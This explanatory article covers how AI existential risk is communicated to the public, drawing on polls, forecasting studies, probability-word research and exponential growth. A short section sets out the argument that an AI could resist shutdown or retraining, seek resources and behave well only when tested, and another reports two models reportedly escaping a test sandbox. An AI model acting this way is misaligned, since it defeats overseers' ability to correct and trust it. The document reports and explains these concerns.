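# Communicating AI Risk and Long-Term Futures to the Public

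## What has to be conveyed, and to whom

Communicating artificial intelligence (AI) risk means presenting forecasts, scenarios and warnings about advanced AI to people who do not work on it. It is a branch of risk communication, a field that developed around nuclear power, disease and the environment. Researchers, company executives, campaigners, journalists and politicians all do it, and they want different things from their audiences.

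Part of the subject is present-day harms, meaning damage that AI already does or that people widely see it as doing, such as bias, lost jobs or harm to children. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, up to and including extinction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Much of the argument about existential risk concerns superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses people in nearly all intellectual work.

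### Forecasts, scenarios, projections and warnings

A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, so that someone can score it later. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, made one in September 2026 when he put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026).

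A scenario describes one way the future could go, not necessarily the most likely one. *AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is a scenario covering a few years in which AI speeds up the building of better AI.

A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. If the computing power behind the largest AI models grows fourfold every year, the largest model in three years will have used 64 times as much as today's. The arithmetic is certain, but the growth may not last, and a person who makes the projection is not promising that it will.

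A warning is a statement that a danger is serious enough to act on. Jacob Coxon gave one when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

Listeners easily confuse scenarios, forecasts and warnings. Someone who reads a scenario as a forecast will think it was wrong as soon as one of its dates passes without the event it described. A warning doesn't have to include a probability, and a 5% chance of a very large harm may justify as urgent a warning as a 50% chance of a smaller one.

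### Why researchers worry about control

Engineers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They train it by adjusting a huge number of internal settings until its outputs score well, and they cannot simply read those settings to learn what the system will do in situations the training did not cover. This matters little while the system only answers questions, but it matters more once companies let it work on its own for hours or days with access to other computers. If the system pursues a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, shutting it down or retraining it would get in the way of that goal. More money, computing power or access would help with almost any goal. This argument does not assume that the system is malicious or conscious. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well during the test and differently afterwards. And if AI does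 much of the work of building the next AI, people have less time to notice and fix faults. If the AI were superintelligent, they might not be able to check its work at all.

Every step of this argument has critics. Some doubt that training produces lasting goals of this kind, or expect engineers to fix failures as they turn up, the way they did with aircraft. Others accept the reasoning but think the danger is decades away.

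### Why it is hard to convey

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compares AI risk with nuclear war. When the film *The Day After* showed Americans a nuclear attack in 1983, viewers already knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. No comparable AI disaster has happened, so most people draw on films instead. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), cited *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

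Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that to most people accepting such a risk "feels like a leap of faith". They rely on the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when one can relate it to oneself. That effect concerns memory, and extending it to disbelief is their own inference. The 2026 polls do not fit their conclusion well, since majorities now say that the risk worries them. It may be easier to get people to agree that AI might be dangerous than to convey how likely the danger is, how it would come about, and what anyone could do about it.

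Experts also disagree about AI risk, and listeners cannot easily tell what the disagreement is about. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, while other specialists think the danger is negligible. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which both experts and the public rate catastrophe as unlikely. Some of this conflict is only apparent, because an event with a 10% chance is unlikely, but a 10% chance of extinction would still be among the largest dangers most people ever face. A researcher can believe both that catastrophe is unlikely and that the danger is grave, though in the news these sound like opposing positions.

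The evidence is also technical. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for tests. Someone who does not know what a sandbox is could take this to mean that a dangerous AI is now loose, or that a program had a bug. To judge how serious the escape was, they would need to know what the models did once outside and whether anyone had told them to try to get out.

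Every estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI rests on argument and on smaller incidents that may or may not resemble the catastrophe, because there are no past human extinctions to count. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car crash because crashes happen every day. A decade without a catastrophe would not show that a 10% forecast for that decade was wrong.

### Two errors and three aims

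Alarm is a belief or fear stronger than the evidence supports, and dismissal is rejecting a possibility that the evidence leaves open. Both depend on the evidence rather than the listener's mood, so a frightened person is not alarmed in this sense if the danger justifies the fear. Someone who has thought about the risk and calmly put it at 1% has not dismissed it.

Real answers are hard to sort in this way. In a poll that the research firm Public First ran for Politico in mid-September 2026, 17% of Americans said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). That is a much stronger claim than Hubinger or Hinton has made, and only a few specialists would defend it, so a good part of that 17% probably counts as alarm. The poll covered six countries, and between 22% and 33% of people in each rated the threat as very low or saw none, according to Irtafax's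 *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Seeing no threat at all comes close to dismissal, but some experts would also rate the threat as very low, and the published figure combines the two answers.

What counts as success depends on the communicator's aim. One aim is understanding, which means the listener can say what the claim is, how sure its author is and on what grounds. Another is concern, which pollsters measure by asking people how worried they are. A third is political action, such as voting on the issue, writing to a representative or joining a campaign. These aims can conflict, because a good explanation can leave people less worried, which would disappoint a communicator who wants to mobilise them.

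Trippenbach and colleagues are open about wanting action, and their paper shows how mobilising people can conflict with informing them. They explain that vivid stories of AI-related suicide lead people to judge such deaths more common than they may be, then recommend these stories for raising the political profile of AI, however common the harm is. This may be sound campaign advice, but it sacrifices accuracy for attention, and a study that scores messages by their power to mobilise will not measure the lost accuracy.

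Warnings can also lead people to do things nobody asked them to do. In September 2026 the polling firm Opinium found that almost one in four British adults had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity (LBC, *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*). These people were evidently concerned, but it is doubtful that they had taken in the argument, because using a chatbot less has little bearing on whether a laboratory keeps control of its most advanced system.

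The Opinium figure also relies on people's own explanations of why they changed, which are weak evidence of cause. Researchers have two better methods. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign people to see different messages, so a difference between the groups' answers is very likely due to the messages. In a pre-post study, they ask the same people before and after a message, usually with no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the message changed their views or they gave the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

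### What the public thinks

The public is already wary of AI, at least in the United States, where most of the polling takes place. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited respondents at random, leaving out polls of volunteers who sign up online. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, though the size of the gap varied with the wording, and many people chose a middle answer when the survey offered one.

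*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the longest series, from the Pew Research Center. In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% recorded in 2023.

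Most people also think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC. In the survey, 64% said AI is developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

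How much concern polls find about AI threatening human survival depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38% of them "very" concerned by Roser's breakdown. Public First offered a graded scale of answers, and 63% of Americans chose "moderate" risk of destruction or higher. Ipsos, polling for ABC News and The Washington Post in October, asked how high the risk was, and 33% rated the risk of human extinction as high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs.

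One can therefore truthfully report that three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival or that a third do. The word "concerned" accounts for much of the difference, since a person can be concerned about an outcome because it seems likely or because it would be terrible. Roser reasonably treats the 73% as the share who believe that the risk exists, but the figure doesn't measure how large they think the risk is.

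People also hold some of these beliefs loosely. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll in which 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that people cannot control it. At least 24% must therefore have called both likely, though they may have meant only that either could happen. Even so, a communicator should not assume that a worried listener has worked out what there is to worry about.

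The public also sees the danger somewhat differently from researchers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people will use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 Americans with 100 prominent AI figures from a *Time* magazine list and found that the public feared AI getting out of control, while the prominent figures talked more about regulation. The comparison is rough, because the prominent figures' views came from magazine interviews and the public's came from a platform built for the study.

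The burst of warnings in September 2026 had little or no effect on overall belief, or its effect faded within weeks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The AP-NORC figure on speed also looks little changed from the 63% who answered "too quickly" in a February survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), although Pew recorded a "not sure" answer for 16% and the two results are not strictly comparable.

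Overall public concern about AI can stay steady while concern changes within political groups. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked more than 20,000 Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned, including 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the liberal share has risen to 61%, while the conservative share is 44%. Anyone warning the public about AI now addresses two groups whose levels of concern are diverging, which was not the case three years ago.

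### Worried, but about other things first

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people say matter most, and AI has scored much lower on salience than on concern. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilise the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, report that people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet in various polls, including Seismic's, around 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

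These answers are compatible, because a person can tell a pollster that she is very concerned about twenty things but can put only one at the top of a list. American polls also hint at why she might rank AI lower, since respondents seem to expect the harm to fall mostly on other people. Gallup found that 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, but only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) puts that 27% seven points above the previous year's share. In the ABC and Post poll, 57% said AI is bad for society and 49% said it is bad for them. Theusch is an exception, since he expects self-driving trucks to take his work and names that as his first worry, ahead of the robots. He sounds resigned about the robots: "I really don't have anything I can do to control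 it".

AI may have moved up the public's list of concerns since the Seismic survey. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey from the weeks before the November midterm elections, half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. About as many were very concerned about people unable to find work (48%), and far more about the price of food and consumer goods (73%) or of petrol and energy (74%). Pew asked about each item separately, so the results show levels of concern rather than a ranking, and the AI question was about the economy rather than extinction. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey that put living costs well ahead of AI, and a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community. Much of the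 political controversy around AI seems to come from effects people notice directly, such as nearby data centers and their electricity bills.

Salience matters most to those who want political action. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when an issue ranks low with the public, officials, lobbies and institutions largely settle the policy among themselves. Low salience is a smaller problem for those who only want the public to understand AI risk, although people rarely sit through a long explanation of an issue they consider a low priority.

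### From researcher to listener

A message about advanced AI changes several times before it reaches someone like Theusch. It begins as a researcher's judgement, which has to become a probability, a date or a rate of growth before anyone can repeat it. Someone may then turn the numbers into a story. Someone also chooses the arguments and examples and frames the message, which means choosing which aspect of the subject to put first, such as extinction or lost jobs. The result frightens people or gives them hope, and it may also give them a sense of efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that they can take part in it. Listeners also judge the speaker, who may be a scientist, a chief executive or an employee who has just resigned. Most people encounter the message in a news report, cut down to a headline and a quotation. Fewer encounter it in a podcast, video, book or public talk,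 where there is time to explain the reasoning. Months or years later the forecast changes or turns out wrong, and the people who heard the original may never hear the correction.

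## Explaining probabilities, dates and fast growth

A researcher who thinks an AI catastrophe is possible but improbable can call it "unlikely" or say "5%". Most people prefer the word. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives two reasons: words feel more natural, and an exact figure can suggest more precision than the speaker has. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues have also measured how readers interpret such words, using sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments.

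### Words or numbers

The IPCC gives its authors a table that ties words to probabilities. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understand the words that way. They recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of which the researchers had reworded so that each main term came up equally often. For each sentence, people gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, another could also open the IPCC's table at any time, and two more saw a numerical range next to each term, either the IPCC's full range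 or a narrower part of it.

Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. When the sentence gave no range, the median estimate (the middle answer when all are put in order) was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". For "very unlikely", that is more than three times the IPCC's ceiling. Printing a range beside the term lowered these medians to 24% and 17%. It takes little effort and helped, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the IPCC's limits, down from 53%. Having the table at hand helped less. For the four main terms, the low and high values that readers gave both fell within the IPCC's limits 13.5% of the time with the table and 6% without it.

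Budescu and three colleagues later repeated the exercise with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and in every sample readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University's announcement of the results, the great majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and printing numbers beside the most extreme words doubled the rate of correct readings. Another option is to move the thresholds to fit ordinary usage. Budescu and others built such a table from American answers and checked it against British and Australian ones. About 40% of readings agreed with it, still a minority but more than the 26% that agreed with the IPCC's own table.

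This pull towards the middle matters for AI because most expert estimates of the chance of extinction are below 50%, so it inflates them. A researcher who thinks the chance is 2% and says "very unlikely" may leave some listeners thinking it is about one in three, and the wording alone would have alarmed them. The size of the effect for AI is a guess, though. Some of the IPCC sentences contained awkward double negatives ("very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue"), which may have pushed estimates up. Budescu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which readers' interpretations changed with the severity of the event, and extinction is an extremely severe one.

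Writers on AI don't share definitions of probability words either. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard talk to estimate the risk and labelled 5–20% "unlikely", a word that covers probabilities up to 33% in an IPCC report. American intelligence agencies use another set of definitions, and *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) notes that such guidelines are often ignored.

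### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Communicators often fear that giving a range will make them look uninformed. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text on unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. The unemployment text put UK unemployment at 1,484,000. Some people saw only that figure. Others also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

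The vague sentence lowered trust in both the numbers and the people who wrote the report. On a seven-point scale, trust in the numbers averaged 4.52 with no uncertainty stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments and found that a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague sentence. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.) The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. Single words such as "estimated" didn't lower trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty in them either. The results held for statistics on migration, which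 divides the British public, and people hostile to immigration reacted to the range like everyone else. In the last experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw one of three versions of its opening. One version gave the unemployment rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and its readers thought the figure less certain but trusted it about as much.

All of these are measured facts, while an AI forecast concerns something that hasn't happened. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this difference. In May 2020, the researchers gave 2,309 British adults either the current number of Covid-19 deaths per day or the number that modellers expected for the following week (591), with or without a range (371 to 1,081 for the projection). The range did not reduce trust in the number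 or its source in either case. An explicit but vague statement of uncertainty again lowered trust in the number. However, Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which giving a range for future Covid deaths made people trust scientists less.

Estimates of weekly deaths in an epidemic come from statistical models with a track record, and nobody has such a model for AI catastrophe. Still, the results give researchers some reason to prefer "somewhere between 2% and 20%" to "there's a lot of uncertainty", and little reason to think that a single figure would increase trust much.

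### What a P(doom) leaves out

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Budescu and colleagues advise forecasters to separate how likely an event is from what would count as the event, and a P(doom) tends to merge the two. One IPCC sentence they used said that a "large abrupt" change in ocean circulation was very unlikely, and readers could disagree about it just because they had different ideas of "large". "Doom" is even vaguer. To compare two people's figures, readers need to know which event each figure refers to, by when and under what conditions, who made the estimate, and how they made it.

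A headline about "the chance of an AI catastrophe" could refer to very different events, and the choice of event can change the number greatly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, the experts' median by 2050 was between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, defined a catastrophe as more than a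 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030.

The exact terms of a forecast matter even for ordinary events. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count under the survey's rules because Anthropic had already released the models, but most newspaper readers would probably say that the event had happened.

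When people quote a probability, its conditions are the easiest part to leave out. The institute asked its experts about a slow world, in which AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median risk of losing a tenth of humanity to AI by 2100 was 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. If we assume for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities, someone who accepts both figures and gives the rapid world a one-in-four chance should put the overall risk at 4% (a quarter of 10% plus three-quarters of 2%). Someone who gives it a three-in-four chance should say 8%. If they quoted only these totals, they would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they actually disagree only about how fast it will progress.

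Who gives a probability matters as much as the question they were asked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and specialists, chosen by the organisers because they disagreed, answered the same question about AI risk. The "concerned" group put the risk at 20% and the "skeptical" group at 0.12%, more than 150 times lower. One group may be roughly right and the other badly wrong, so this spread is different from the range around an unemployment figure, which statisticians expect to contain the true value.

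Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that every P(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something given what they know. The only formal requirement is consistency. A person who gives a 10% chance of extinction can't also give a 5% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control, because the second event includes the first. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as the Financial Times columnist Tim Harford reported in September 2026.

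### Three estimates that seem to conflict

Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares. A newer project, Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), uses AI systems as forecasters. Harford reports that their forecasts for the chance of AI killing about a billion people are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The table adds estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 experts, the closest thing to an update of the 2023 survey, although the panel and the question are different.

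| Who | Event | By when and on what condition | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within ten years, no condition stated | More than 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100, if AI progress is slow | Medians 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
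| The same experts | The same | By 2030, 2050 and 2100, if AI progress is rapid | Medians 1%, 5%, 10% |
| AIRO's AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | By 2030 and 2050 | Below 0.5%, below 5% |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. The 2023 researchers' 5% is compatible with AIRO's figures, because the researchers could have been thinking of a catastrophe in 2150, or of one in which people survive but permanently lose power.

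Hubinger and AIRO disagree, even allowing for their different definitions and dates. AIRO's figure is for AI killing a billion people by 2050. Extinction within ten years of September 2026 would count toward that, so AIRO's figure implies a chance of extinction by 2036 below 5%. Hubinger's figure is more than twice that.

It is hard to say how much weight AIRO deserves. AI forecasters have become very good at questions that resolve within months. One won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, in September 2026, and AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that it is still unclear how far this success carries over to less ordinary questions, and that AI did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it, about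 a year earlier, on conditional questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Nobody has checked these systems on forecasts that look anywhere near as far ahead as 2050. AIRO's designers partly address this by also forecasting smaller AI disasters, such as the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which may happen or fail to happen in time for someone to score the forecasts.

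### Medians, means and yearly rates

The 2023 survey's two headline numbers, 5% and 16.2%, are the median and mean of the same answers. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum, 81, divided by five, or 16.2%, and most of that comes from the 63% answer.

The median, 5%, describes a typical respondent, and a few extreme answers barely move it. The mean, 16%, is a sensible estimate for someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right, because it gives each answer the same weight. A reporter who writes that "the average AI researcher" sees a 16% chance of catastrophe misleads readers, since most respondents gave less than that. "At least half of researchers gave 5% or more" and "at least half gave 5% or less" are both true, but they leave very different impressions.

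The decimal in 16.2% is of no use to a general reader. Budescu and colleagues hold that a message should be as precise as its evidence, and by that principle even "about 16%" is arguably too precise. The number also depends on how the question is asked. The survey used several wordings to ask 2,778 researchers about extinction risk, and people who type in their own figure may answer differently from people who choose from a list.

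Hubinger's ten-year figure of 10% can also be expressed as a yearly risk. If the risk r is the same every year, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − r)^10. Setting that equal to 0.9 gives r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year (roughly 1 in 95). This is slightly more than 1% because each year's risk applies only if the earlier years went well. The same yearly risk would add up to 27% over thirty years and 41% over fifty. AIRO's ceiling of 5% by 2050 works out at about 0.2% a year.

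A yearly rate lets people compare AI with risks they already think about in yearly terms, such as floods or car accidents. But few people who worry about superintelligence believe that the risk is constant. They expect it to be small until AI reaches some level of capability, then much larger until either something goes badly wrong or people learn to control the systems. On that view, "1% a year" is too high for next year and too low for the dangerous period, and extending it over fifty years makes no sense. The ten-year figure is safer to repeat because it doesn't require anyone to assume how the risk is spread across those years.

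### The dispute over giving a number at all

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, calls the risk of AI killing humanity "completely unquantifiable". He thinks the estimates from AI companies' staff are guesswork, and that expressing them as percentages only makes them look mathematical. Still, he says it would be unwise to discount the fear completely.

Harford is more interested in how people use the numbers. He notes that people often make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and he suspects that swapping P(doom) estimates may be a way of avoiding serious conversations about AI. He retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe manufacturer whose strategists carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it. The machines turned out to include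 laptops and game consoles, so the forecast could have been exactly right and still been no help. A correct P(doom) would have the same weakness, since a government couldn't learn from a figure of 10% how the catastrophe would happen or which precaution would prevent it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against basing policy on AI existential risk probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a repost of their 2024 essay with a new preface. They see only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is to extrapolate from similar past events, as car insurers do, and it does an insurer little harm if choosing different past data shifts the estimate by 20%. The second is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory, which partly works for asteroid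 impacts because they are purely physical. The third is to offer a personal judgement. For AI, they argue, the candidates for similar events are animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, and none of these helps predict whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. There is no reliable theory either. That leaves judgement, and putting a percentage on it makes it seem as authoritative as the numbers from insurers and weather forecasters, who use tested methods.

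Their complaint is mainly about government. A state that restricts the open release of AI models places a burden on particular people and companies. It owes them a justification they can examine, and "a forecaster said 10%" does not meet that standard. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and the new preface says the essay is for people who receive these probabilities, especially policymakers, and is not an attempt to stop AI safety advocates from using them.

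Defenders of numbers can accept much of this and still ask what the alternative is. A government that does nothing about AI extinction is acting as though the probability were low, and it has no better method for arriving at "low" than Hubinger has for "more than 10%". Words can also hide disagreement. The concerned and skeptical groups in the adversarial collaboration could both have called the risk "unlikely but serious", even though their estimates were more than 150 times apart. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that policy debates on complicated subjects become much harder without a set of probabilities to refer to. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who is now part of AIRO, came to similar conclusions from studying experts whose predictions were too vague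 for anyone to hold them to account. His remedy was to define the event, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happened, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is human extinction.

Working out a number can also be useful even if nobody believes the result. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to attach probabilities to part of an argument that an AI system was safe from misuse by hackers. That part had seven components, and to be 95% confident in the whole they needed 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They found it hard to produce credible figures but thought the attempt improved the argument. The same arithmetic applies to a case for doom. A story with seven independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 48% chance of being entirely true, and a listener who finds every step convincing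 probably won't notice this.

The critics are right that most listeners can't tell a judgement from a measurement, and a bare "10%" doesn't help them. Their remedy is weaker if it means going back to words, given how people read "very unlikely". A round figure would meet much of both objections if it came with the name of the person who holds it, the event, the date and a contrasting estimate from someone equally qualified, though that is too long for most headlines. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers and risk analysts also use ways of expressing uncertainty without probabilities. The worldspiritsockpuppet blog post *how do we make uncertainty usable* rejects the objection to subjective probabilities. It still suggests producing numbers that existing risk procedures would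 accept, since a lack of admissible numbers may be why institutions have responded so little.

### Dates

When a newspaper reports that someone "expects" human-level AI in a certain year, that year is usually the middle of a wide range. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A newspaper could report this as "AGI by 2034", "a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2027" or "a one-in-four chance that AGI takes until after 2045". All three are accurate, but some would alarm people much more than others. Giving the early and late dates together takes only a few more words. People can misread the year in a scenario's title in the same way.

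Alexander also separates the date when AI could do the jobs from the date when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. An office worker who hears "AGI by 2034" and assumes her job will end that year overlooks this gap. By Alexander's numbers, she might well have another decade.

Forecast dates can also come with conditions that are easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 50% odds that a major AI-driven harm event would happen by 2035, assuming one happens at all, and 62% odds that one would happen by 2050. Multiplying the two suggests a chance of about 31% by 2035, though this is approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the combined answers. A reader who sees "50% by 2035" without the condition gets a figure about 60% higher than the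 one the experts' answers imply.

### Fast growth

Suppose an infection has 100 cases and the number doubles every three days. Someone who sees 100 new cases in the first three days, and expects the same increase every three days, will predict 1,100 cases after 30 days. The correct number is 102,400. Psychologists call this tendency to underestimate compound growth "exponential growth bias" and have demonstrated it in experiments since the 1970s. In experiments early in the Covid-19 pandemic, people showed this bias when estimating case numbers, and a short explanation of the error improved their estimates.

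The way a growth rate is expressed probably matters too. Growth of 10.4% a month is the same as doubling every seven months, but only the doubling time lets an ordinary listener work out in their head what happens after two years. Much of the evidence about AI progress shows this kind of growth, so a listener who extends a straight line from recent experience will tend to dismiss it.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a doubling will go on. Covid cases never kept doubling for long, because people stayed at home or became immune. Astral Codex Ten lists things that could change the AI trend. A shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow it, existing AI might prove unsuited to some jobs in a way that its other weaknesses currently hide, and AI that helps to build better AI could speed it up. Someone who has just learned about exponential growth bias may trust a steep curve too readily,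 so an explanation of compound growth ought to include the reasons it might stop.

The best-known attempt to turn AI's growth into everyday terms is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR calculates it would succeed half the time. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at just under an hour and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. The horizon had therefore grown by about half an hour in the previous seven months, and a reader who expected it to keep growing by that amount would have predicted roughly two and a half hours by December 2026, 21 months later. Three doublings over the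 same period would give about eight hours, and the best models passed that length well before December 2026.

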